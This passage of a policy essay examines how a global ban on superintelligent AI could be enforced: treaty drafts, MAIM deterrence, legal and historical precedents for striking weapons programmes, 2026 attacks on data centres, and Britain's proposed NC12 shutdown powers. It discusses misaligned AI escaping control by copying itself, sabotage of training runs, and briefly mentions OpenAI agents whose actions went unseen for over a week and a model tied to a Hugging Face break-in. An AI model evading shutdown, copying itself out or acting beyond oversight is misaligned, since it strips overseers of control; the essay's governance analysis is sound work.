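| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours |

The figures for the largest clusters are optimistic, because chips waste more time as their number grows.

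The first row shows why the registration limit is 16 chips. Someone with a cluster just small enough to avoid registration would need five years to break the general ban. But 63 such clusters working together would match the thousand-chip cluster, which is why the drafts restrict research on training across scattered machines.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would have cost about $31 million, which a medium-sized company could afford. With their servers and cooling, a thousand chips draw between one and two megawatts and fit inside an ordinary commercial building, which an analyst could not tell from its neighbours in a satellite image. Governments would have to find the chips through sales records, electricity use, informants and spying, all of which Scher and colleagues recommend.

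The drafts also assume that governments have time to talk, which the table makes doubtful. Under Article XI, a government accused of cheating has five days to explain itself, but a cluster of 10,000 chips would exceed the cap in three. Sanctions usually take months to have any effect. The peaceful steps can work only if authorities discover an illegal cluster before training starts, or if the operator has few chips. Both drafts let states skip those steps in an emergency, and nearly every discovery of a large cluster after training has started would be an emergency.

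Force would also fail against dispersed hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has ten million chips of this speed. They could form 10,000 separate clusters, each able to reach the cap in a month, and no air force could watch and destroy them all. Attacks become conceivable only after governments have gathered most chips into known facilities and only a handful of violators remain. Even then, a strike on day 20 of a training run may gain little if the developer has stored a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere, because another thousand chips could finish training it in nine days.

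But missing one violation would probably not be fatal. The cap is below the scale of models that people already use, so one run slightly above it is unlikely to produce ASI, at least until algorithms improve a good deal. This margin also makes an attack harder to justify, since the attacker would be killing people to uphold the ban rather than to stop a system that was about to escape.

### From a dispute to an attack

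If the accused government's explanation under Article XI does not settle the matter, the Executive Council may arbitrate. If it confirms a violation, it can order extra monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend action under Article XII. Since the council needs unanimity, either of its two founders, the United States and China, could apparently block a finding against itself. The procedure is therefore better suited to disciplining other countries than to settling a dispute between those two.

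Article XII of MIRI's proposed agreement would let signatories act on credible evidence that someone is trying to build ASI. They could restrict trade, freeze assets, deny visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facilities involved. They would have to limit harm to bystanders, publicly explain their actions and stop when the forbidden work stops.

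The book's draft calls these operations "Protective Actions". It would allow states to sabotage AI development by cyberattack, seize chips, or destroy hardware by military means, but not to annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for changing another country's government. It bases these actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action.

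Three of its provisions deserve more attention than the air strikes. Article II presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is trying to build ASI, so a hospital group that secretly trained an oversized diagnostic model would meet part of the test for being attacked, whatever it intended. Article XII lets the attacking state decide whether to strike, because the Executive Council reviews an operation only afterwards. Signatories also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate for it. A government whose data centre had just been destroyed seems unlikely to keep that promise, especially if it denied the violation.

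The two drafts also differ on who judges whether an attack was proper. The book's council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and mostly decides by majority with no vetoes. This is fairer to smaller countries than a council of two. But the United States or China could be outvoted about an attack on its own territory, which makes either less likely to sign.

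### Deterrence without a treaty

The other well-known proposal does not depend on a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Each would threaten to sabotage the other's project, so both would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back.

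A state following MAIM would begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If the rival carried on, it would move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop. To keep the threats believable, both countries would avoid fortifying their data centres and build them far from cities so that an attack killed fewer civilians. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a simple version of MAIM needs no new treaty, while more stable versions would include inspections and enforcement.

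The resemblance to nuclear deterrence is partly misleading. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula that helps to explain why. Suppose a state is considering a nuclear first strike that has a probability π of disarming its enemy. Success brings a prize worth *V*, failure brings retaliation that costs *D*, and the attempt itself costs *I*. The state is indifferent when π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* = 0. The prize that would tempt it to attack is therefore

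*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, in arbitrary units, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. If the chance is 10%, the prize must exceed 910. Missiles hidden in submarines keep the chance of success low, so both sides can wait rather than strike.

In a race to build AI that matches or exceeds people, waiting is dangerous because the loser may be unable to retaliate if the winner controls its system, and both are ruined if the winner doesn't. MAIM tries to make up for the missing retaliation by attacking before the system exists. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare it with US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and reject criticism that judges it by the standards of nuclear retaliation.

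Hendrycks and Khoja appeal to two fears: that a rival will build ASI and use it to dominate everyone else, and that the rival will lose control of it. These fears call for different policies. A government that fears domination has no objection to its own project and will relax if it catches up, whereas one that fears misalignment should worry about its own and its allies' projects as much as its rival's.

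The two motives can lead to very different responses. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's critical essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, counts stealing a model's weights as sabotage because it narrows the gap between the countries. That makes sense if the fear is domination, but if the model is misaligned, the thief now has a dangerous system too. Evidence that a rival had solved the control problem would reassure a government that feared misalignment but alarm one that feared conquest.

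Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish two old dangers of arms races, falling behind a rival and stumbling into war, from a new one, losing control of the technology itself. MAIM's most straightforward prediction, that great powers resist domination, is based on the old dangers and would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

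### Seeing the danger and drawing the line

A state that plans to sabotage an AI project must know when to act, and Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks governments will often get this wrong. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and attack a project that was only going to provide ordinary cloud computing. They might also miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations because its developers had used much less infrastructure than American companies did. Fear of such surprises could push each side to attack before the other did. Closer monitoring would also increase the risk of theft, since spies who monitor a project can steal from it.

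Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to ASI dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would at least encourage governments to allow inspections. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it does not show that MAIM solves it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the argument is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage, and needs a successful threat to get the inspections. OpenAI took more than a week to find out what its own agents were doing in July 2026, and a foreign intelligence service would have much less access than OpenAI had.

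The red line, the act that would trigger an attack, is just as contentious. Hendrycks proposes "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. MIRI considers this far too late, since a country that waits for it may have almost no time left to act. AI also takes over research gradually, and Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work that coding agents do for AI engineers. A country could advance in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing.

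Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold. The comparison is weakened by the fact that an attack that blacks out a country is obvious when it happens, while a company can let its AI do a little more of the research each month without anyone outside noticing.

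The treaty drafts avoid this vagueness by counting operations, but the count is a less direct measure of danger. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about red lines, and even supporters saw problems in applying them. One observed that the more concrete a line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger behind it. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That description fits the 10²⁴ limit well, because two governments can agree on whether someone crossed it without agreeing on whether the resulting model is dangerous. I think negotiators would value that more than precision about the risk in a rule that might lead to war, but no one has asked them.

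### Delay, retaliation and dispersed chips

Even a government with a clear view of its rival's AI project may only slow it through sabotage. MIRI notes that developers who discover a corrupted training run can return to an earlier saved version. Physical attacks would have to reach chips at many sites under different operators. In war games that MIRI's analyst had watched, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies can rebuild data centres, move training elsewhere or put it underground. A delay of some months may not deter anyone seeking world dominance.

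Hendrycks and Khoja answer that leading projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and too hot to hide easily. A determined state could also block the supply of new chips for months or years. Protecting a project against all this would take its owner time and money, so the threat would slow the race even if nobody carried it out. This argument is convincing for the largest projects while they remain so large, but much less so for the thousand-chip clusters that could break the treaty's cap. MIRI would prefer to set red lines earlier, at chip factories and concentrations of computing power, to prevent advanced projects from starting.

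Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better security could make matters worse, because if AI projects become very hard to hack or sabotage, MAIM will rest on the threat of missiles alone. The gentler steps meant to give both sides time to back down would no longer work.

Missile threats are least believable between nuclear powers. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review did not rule out a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore decide that possible American dominance is a smaller risk than probable war. Governments also regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the stakes, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right,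 but both governments would have to change their views before the crisis. Otherwise, one side would consider a strike self-defence and the other would consider it an unprovoked attack.

Yudkowsky addresses the nuclear problem with the example of North Korea, which he says has about 50 bombs. If it built a secret data centre from stolen chips, he would want the United States and China to demand that it shut the site down, and to destroy the site with conventional weapons if it refused. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because that would be suicidal. But North Korea is the easier case, since it would face two much stronger countries acting together. If China or the United States broke the ban, the other would have to attack an equal, and the coalition meant to enforce the ban would already have broken up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI,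 lists a world that relies on threats of sabotage among the paths with an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and favours a coordinated halt.

Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, have sought stability without threats of attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, so that a rival gains less by attacking it. This is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Resilience is a sensible response to the fear of a rival, but it offers little protection against misalignment. A data centre that can survive foreign sabotage may also be harder for outsiders to stop if its owner loses control of the AI.

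### States outside the agreement, and the claim of law enforcement

A ban that bound only member countries would move AI development to other countries. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once the United States and China do, some for security or access to AI infrastructure and others because of sanctions. The book's draft would also deny AI chips to countries that stay out. If these measures failed, Article XII would apply to non-members too, and it would still apply to a country that had joined and lawfully withdrawn.

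This is very different from the nuclear treaty that both drafts draw on. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, but the treaty gave its members no right to bomb them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that authorises force against a non-member unless the non-member attacks first. The argument for force in the book's notes is that a single ASI would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, wherever someone built it. If that is true, letting a country opt out makes no sense, but a government that rejects the premise would see powerful states claiming the right to bomb outsiders over a danger that only those states believe in.

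Yudkowsky replies that force under a treaty is law enforcement. People who pay their taxes know that the police will not come for them, which makes the state's power very different from a bandit's, although both ultimately rest on violence. He wants force against illegal AI training to be equally "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". Governments would know the limits and the penalty years in advance, and if they believed the warnings, nobody would fire a missile. He thinks vague warnings are more dangerous than blunt ones, and cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he had misread British diplomatic language as conciliatory. MIRI adds that frightened states may attack AI projects anyway, so a treaty with inspections and a procedure for disputes would give them an alternative.

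The argument works fairly well for members. They would have accepted the limits, helped write the procedure and agreed to the penalty, and an attack after a failed inspection and months of sanctions would be very different from an improvised emergency response. The argument is much weaker for outsiders. Advance notice shows them how to avoid an attack, but it gives no one authority over them, and Yudkowsky himself concedes that predictable force can be unjust. MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for lawful military action, but Chapter VII leaves the decision to the Security Council, while the drafts let a state act without it.

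Ordinary law enforcement also separates the people who accuse from the people who judge. Under both drafts, one state could assess the evidence, declare an emergency and attack, and answer questions only afterward. Requiring the council's approval before any military operation would bring the procedure much closer to policing. But approval would take time, and a violator with 10,000 chips would need only three days.

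## What does the record of force against weapons programmes show?

Governments have several times attacked a weapons programme before it produced a weapon. Nobody has yet attacked anything to stop a misaligned AI, so these attacks are the closest evidence on whether destroying a data centre would work and how other countries would react.

### The law on striking first

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Lawyers generally recognise three exceptions. A state can consent to force on its own territory. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII after it identifies a threat to peace. And under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", but it must report its actions to the Council immediately.

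Lawyers disagree about whether a state must be attacked before it may use force in self-defence. Ackerman (2003), in *International Law and the Preemptive Use of Force Against Iraq*, set out both positions for the US Congress. Read literally, Article 51 of the UN Charter leaves any earlier use of force to the Security Council, and a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice supports that reading. Other lawyers think the article preserves an older right to strike first. The limits of that right come from the case of the *Caroline*, an American ship that British troops sank in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". The force must also be proportionate to the need.

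Most specialists now accept a slightly looser test. Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that a state may act on clear evidence of an armed attack in the reasonably near future. Gill argues that also allowing force against an attack that might come at some unknown date would make self-defence almost the same as preventive war.

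A training run abroad would be unlikely to meet even the looser test. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI development. They found it "extremely unlikely" that the development would amount to an imminent armed attack, which would be needed to justify self-defence. They think corrupting training data could sometimes be lawful, because it would usually fall short of force, but not if it coerced China over matters that China is entitled to decide for itself. Their argument could therefore cover the first steps of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, but not missile strikes.

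Corn and Jensen were writing about rivalry, and the legal case is weaker still if the fear is misalignment. In a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog about Israel's 2025 attack on Iran, the first question is whether the act Israel feared would be an armed attack at all. A nuclear strike obviously would be, but a company that loses control of its model has not attacked anyone, and its own country might be the first victim. A government could compare an escaped AI to a terrorist group operating from foreign soil, against which the United States and some other countries claim a right of self-defence. But it could not make that comparison before the model exists.

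The law also does not clearly make an exception for threats to survival. In 1996 the International Court of Justice left open whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its "very survival would be at stake", but, as Ackerman notes, the court was not considering pre-emptive attack.

Lawyers have a separate doctrine, called necessity, for dangers that nobody intends. In March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn its oil before more of it reached the coast. No state protested. This may be the nearest legal precedent for using force against an accident, but the target was a wreck at sea rather than a working building in another country. Necessity also cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory rule, one that no state may depart from, and Gill notes that the ban on force is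 widely accepted as such a rule.

Consent and Security Council authorisation are more promising. Members of an AI treaty could agree to enforcement in advance, although lawyers dispute whether such consent still counts if the government objects when enforcement begins. The treaty could not bind countries that never joined. The Security Council has more freedom because it can act on a threat to peace even when there is no aggressor. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat. But the companies closest to ASI are in the United States and China, and each country could veto action against itself.

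### The Baruch Plan

American officials tried to get round the Security Council veto in 1946. They feared a race to build atomic bombs, which only the United States then had. In June, Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. It would have wide powers to inspect, and violators would face swift penalties that no permanent member could veto. Once the controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

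The Soviet Union objected that it would have to admit inspectors and give up its veto while the Americans still had their bombs. It proposed banning and destroying the weapons first and keeping the veto. In December the commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the United States and the Soviet Union never reached agreement. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

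The plan was never enforced, so it provides no evidence about whether penalties would have worked. It does show how hard it is to get a powerful country that is behind in a race to accept them. The drafts of an AI treaty would put China in a similar position. A cap on training would stop both China and the United States, but American companies would keep the better models they already had. China's position is easier than the Soviet Union's was in two respects. China is months behind rather than years, and it would help run the system from the start, whereas the Soviet Union expected to be outvoted.

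### Osirak and Iraq's secret programme

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. It told the Security Council that it had removed a "terrible nuclear threat to its existence", a pure securitizing move. Israel's cabinet, the audience whose consent the raid needed, had already accepted this claim, but the Security Council did not. According to Ackerman, the Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called for compensation. The United States, Israel's closest ally, voted for the condemnation.

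The raid achieved its immediate purpose, since the reactor never operated. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, using new Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, which was slower and more difficult, yet a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Nobody can know what Saddam Hussein would have done with a working reactor, though French technicians and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert plutonium unnoticed.

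Foreign intelligence services missed most of this work. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors working under a Security Council resolution found more than twenty. They uncovered the programme and dismantled it.

Scher and colleagues cite the international response to Iraq's nuclear violations in the 1990s as a precedent for force under their AI agreement. It is a good precedent for inspections backed by the threat of force, but a much weaker precedent for a state acting on its own judgement, because the UN Security Council had authorised the war over Kuwait and then set the terms of disarmament. The bombing also left much of the programme for the inspectors to find.

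An AI developer whose data centre had been bombed could respond as Iraq did, by secretly spreading its work over smaller sites. That would be slower and less efficient, as uranium enrichment was for Iraq, but harder to monitor. A strike that delays a project by two years might therefore leave the attacker knowing less about it when the danger returns.

### Syria and Stuxnet

Israel's second attack on a reactor had a better result. On 6 September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert, that Israeli and American intelligence agencies believed was a reactor built with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb it. His agencies were confident it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

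Syria denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and put up another building on the site. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. Syria did not rebuild it. Defenders of the raid often point out that Islamic State fighters later overran much of the surrounding province.

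Several conditions helped the Israeli strike on Al Kibar succeed. The project depended on a foreign supplier and a single building far from any city. Israel kept quiet about the strike for more than ten years, so the Syrian government could pretend that little had happened and had less reason to retaliate. Gill attributes the weak international protest to secrecy on both sides and does not regard it as evidence that the law had changed. A secret government AI project in one remote place might resemble Al Kibar, but a leading AI company has customers, investors and thousands of employees, and nobody could destroy its main data centre quietly.

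Stuxnet, a malicious computer program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the main precedent for sabotage without bombs. It attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the type of uranium that bombs need. The program changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. The United States and Israel probably made it, although neither has admitted it. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. They disagree about how long this delayed Iran, but its total output of enriched uranium continued to grow.

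Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Natanz. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, but Corn and Jensen point out that no state has officially said so. Governments may like that ambiguity because it lets the victim avoid retaliating.

Corrupting the data in a training run would be similar in method to sabotaging centrifuges, but it would carry an additional risk. A broken centrifuge stops working, whereas developers who failed to notice the tampering might finish training a model whose behaviour neither they nor the saboteur had chosen. A government that fears misalignment should therefore prefer sabotage that visibly stops the run.

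### The invasion of Iraq on false intelligence

In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Australia invaded Iraq. They feared that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, was trying again to build a nuclear one, and might pass such weapons to terrorists. The American and British governments based their legal case mainly on Security Council resolutions from 1990 and 1991, but Bush also claimed a right of self-defence. Ackerman, writing within a month of the invasion, doubted that it met the traditional tests for self-defence, because Iraq had not attacked the United States and did not appear about to do so.

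The central factual claims were wrong. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States and its allies sent to look for the weapons, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. One much-discussed piece of evidence was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy correctly thought they were for ordinary rockets.

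UN inspectors had been working in Iraq since November 2002. Less than two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The governments that invaded therefore had better information than their own but did not trust it. Some of their distrust was reasonable, since Iraq had deceived inspectors for years. But they tended to treat the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden its programme successfully, which made it very difficult for Iraq to prove its innocence.

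AI chips are more like Iraq's aluminium tubes than like a reactor, because they can be bought for a forbidden use or an ordinary one. A government that already expects the worst will assume the forbidden use. An official who believes a dangerous AI would behave well during tests could also dismiss every reassuring inspection, as supporters of the invasion of Iraq did.

### Iran since June 2025

In the newest and largest case, Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign in June 2025. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60%, a short technical step from the roughly 90% typical for weapons. Gill considered the attacks unlawful because there was no agreement that Iran was close to having a weapon and no open sign that it was preparing to use one, and because talks were still going on. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action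 Against Iran Under International Law* argues instead that Israel was lawfully responding to an imminent attack. Governments were divided too. The United States, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself, according to an essay on Just Security, a law and policy website.

A second, much longer war began at the end of February 2026. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that neither self-defence nor Security Council authorisation covered the American attacks.

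The physical damage has lasted. The 2025 campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition outsiders do not know, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council there was no evidence of repairs at the sites damaged in either year. Iran has therefore been without the plants central to its programme for at least 16 months, a substantial delay.

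The attacks were far less successful against the uranium Iran had already enriched. Grossi put the stockpile at 440.9 kg, and ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who think it could be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. By June 2026, however, the IAEA had no current information about the stockpile and was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to the Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in 2025.

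Iran declared a plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that morning. Reuters reported that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

### Attacks on data centres

Armies have now attacked data centres as well. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure, the shared computers that companies rent over the internet. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran four days later. According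 to NDTV, a missile hit another Tehran data centre, belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, on 11 March.

In July, Iran fired missiles at Amazon's site in Bahrain and called the attack retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant (w.media, *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, 2026). Fear of misaligned AI had nothing to do with any of these attacks. RUSI's analysts think Iran wanted to raise the cost of the war, frighten investors and disrupt daily life, and they doubt that it knew whether the buildings held military data.

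The damage was worse than the first reports suggested. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Amazon's account of broken structures, lost power and water damage from firefighting. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail independently, so customers can keep copies of their data in more than one. In September it announced that it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones or only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage in Bahrain extended across several zones and exceeded what the system could withstand. Six months after the first attacks, Amazon was still working to replace the equipment.

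Most of its customers had nevertheless resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Goldman (2026) notes in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that builders can do little to protect data centres from bombs and rely on spare capacity elsewhere.

These attacks support both sides of the argument about striking AI projects. Cheap drones can put a modern data centre out of action for months, so the threat of a strike is believable. But an attack destroys a computing service only if its owner has no copy and nowhere else to run it. A large training run would be harder to move than a bank's website, because it needs thousands of closely connected chips and spare ones are scarce, though the partly trained model would be easy to save.

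Even when a state is entitled to use force, the laws of war restrict what it may attack. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that a data centre with both civilian and military users may be a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. Moffet and Travers consider the Iranian attacks probable war crimes, and say the strikes on Tehran risk being unlawful too, because a bomb cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building. A company training a commercial model may contribute nothing to military action. Its data centre would then be a civilian object, which no army may lawfully attack, however dangerous the model is.

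### How chips and code differ from uranium

Chips are in some ways easier to disable than nuclear material. Enriched uranium can sit in a tunnel for decades without electricity, whereas chips become outdated within years and need constant power and cooling. An attacker could stop a training run by destroying a substation. But chips are also easier to replace. Uranium enrichment needs specialised plants that few countries have, while companies buy and rent AI chips in huge numbers. The owner of a ruined cluster might have another one working within weeks if it could find the capacity.

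A finished model is much harder to destroy than either. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors have lost track of 440.9 kg of uranium, which Iran can move only in heavy containers. They would have little chance of tracking every copy of a file, so force would have to be used before training ended. Knowledge of how to train the model would survive anyway, as bomb-making expertise did among Iraq's scientists.

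Osirak and Al Kibar were single-purpose sites, and no city depended on either. But banks, hospitals and public services may all depend on the building where a company trains its AI models. The treaty drafts propose monitored facilities that would separate advanced training from those services.

Governments also have an agreed scale for uranium enrichment. They know that 60% is close to weapons grade, and an inspector can settle a dispute about the level by testing a sample. Yet in 2025 they disagreed about how close Iran was to a bomb. They have no comparable scale for AI. The operation count in the treaty drafts measures only the size of a training run, and no test of a partly trained model would yet convince both its owner and a potential attacker that people were about to lose control of it.

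## Could a government shut down computing in an AI emergency?

A government can order a company to switch off a data centre on its territory, and send in police and engineers if the company refuses. It could also take larger actions, from closing every AI data centre in the country to cutting off the internet or disabling electronics over a wide area. Shutting down a single data centre does little against an AI system that has already copied itself elsewhere, and the largest actions could do as much harm as the system itself.

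### One data centre

The least disruptive way to stop an AI system is to end the programs that run it, which leaves everything else in the building working. If the software can't be trusted to respond to commands, engineers can disconnect the network. The system may keep running, but it can't reach anything outside, and investigators can examine it. Cutting the power is more certain if someone also turns off the batteries and backup generators, but it erases the machines' working memory, which may hold evidence. In all three cases the model's weights stay on disk, so the operator can start it again.

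Many data-centre operators only rent out space, electricity and network connections to companies that own the servers. They can cut off a customer but may not know which model the customer is running. To stop one AI system, a government may therefore have to go to the customer. An order to close the building would shut down every customer's servers.

In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel told fellow MPs that Britain has "no big red button" for shutting down a dangerous data centre (*Preparedness for National Emergencies*, 2026). Sobel had drafted New Clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends Britain's network security rules to more companies. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, helped to propose the clause. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, 11 other MPs supported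 it, including Conservatives and a former science minister. The clause shares its "kill switch" nickname with a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act.

NC12 would let ministers make regulations that gave them "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) has the full text. Before using the powers, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

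1. There is a security or operational compromise in an important computer network.
2. An AI system used or deployed by a data centre caused the compromise or contributed to it, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means".
3. The compromise poses a catastrophic risk. It must be reasonably likely to contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, a significant loss of national security or defence capability, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

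"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than proof. The minister could act on incomplete evidence, although a court could later ask whether that evidence justified the belief.

The phrase about autonomous and non-autonomous means makes the power much broader than its nickname suggests. The power covers a criminal gang that uses an AI tool to break into the electricity grid as well as an AI that does so against its operator's wishes. Because it covers both, a minister could act without first finding out which had happened, and someone who considers misalignment a fantasy could still support the clause.

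In another respect, NC12 is narrower than its supporters say. Sobel told MPs that it would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, made the same claim. But the first condition requires that a compromise has already happened, and the second applies only to AI available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. A company could train a dangerous model in secret without meeting either condition. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in would probably have fallen outside the power too, even if OpenAI had run it in London, because OpenAI had not released it.

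ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the clause as possibly the first legal definition of superintelligence. The word appears only in a separate requirement that ministers report every six months on what might cause an AI emergency. Superintelligent AI is one of the examples they must consider.

### Preparation and checks

The most practical part of NC12 covers preparation for an emergency. Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up a secure channel for the minister's orders, and hold regular exercises to check that an order could arrive and take effect. Before reopening after a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. An operator that failed in these duties would commit an offence, and officials could then close its premises or turn off its systems themselves.

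These duties address a weakness in emergency powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency, including regulations that requisition property or ban specified activities. But switches have to be installed and night staff trained beforehand, because a regulation made during the emergency would come too late for either.

NC12 has two main checks, which apply to different actions. Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to explain it to Parliament and try to arrange a debate in each House. Officials who used their powers to enforce the operators' duties would have to give written reasons and tell the company that it could apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, or order compensation.

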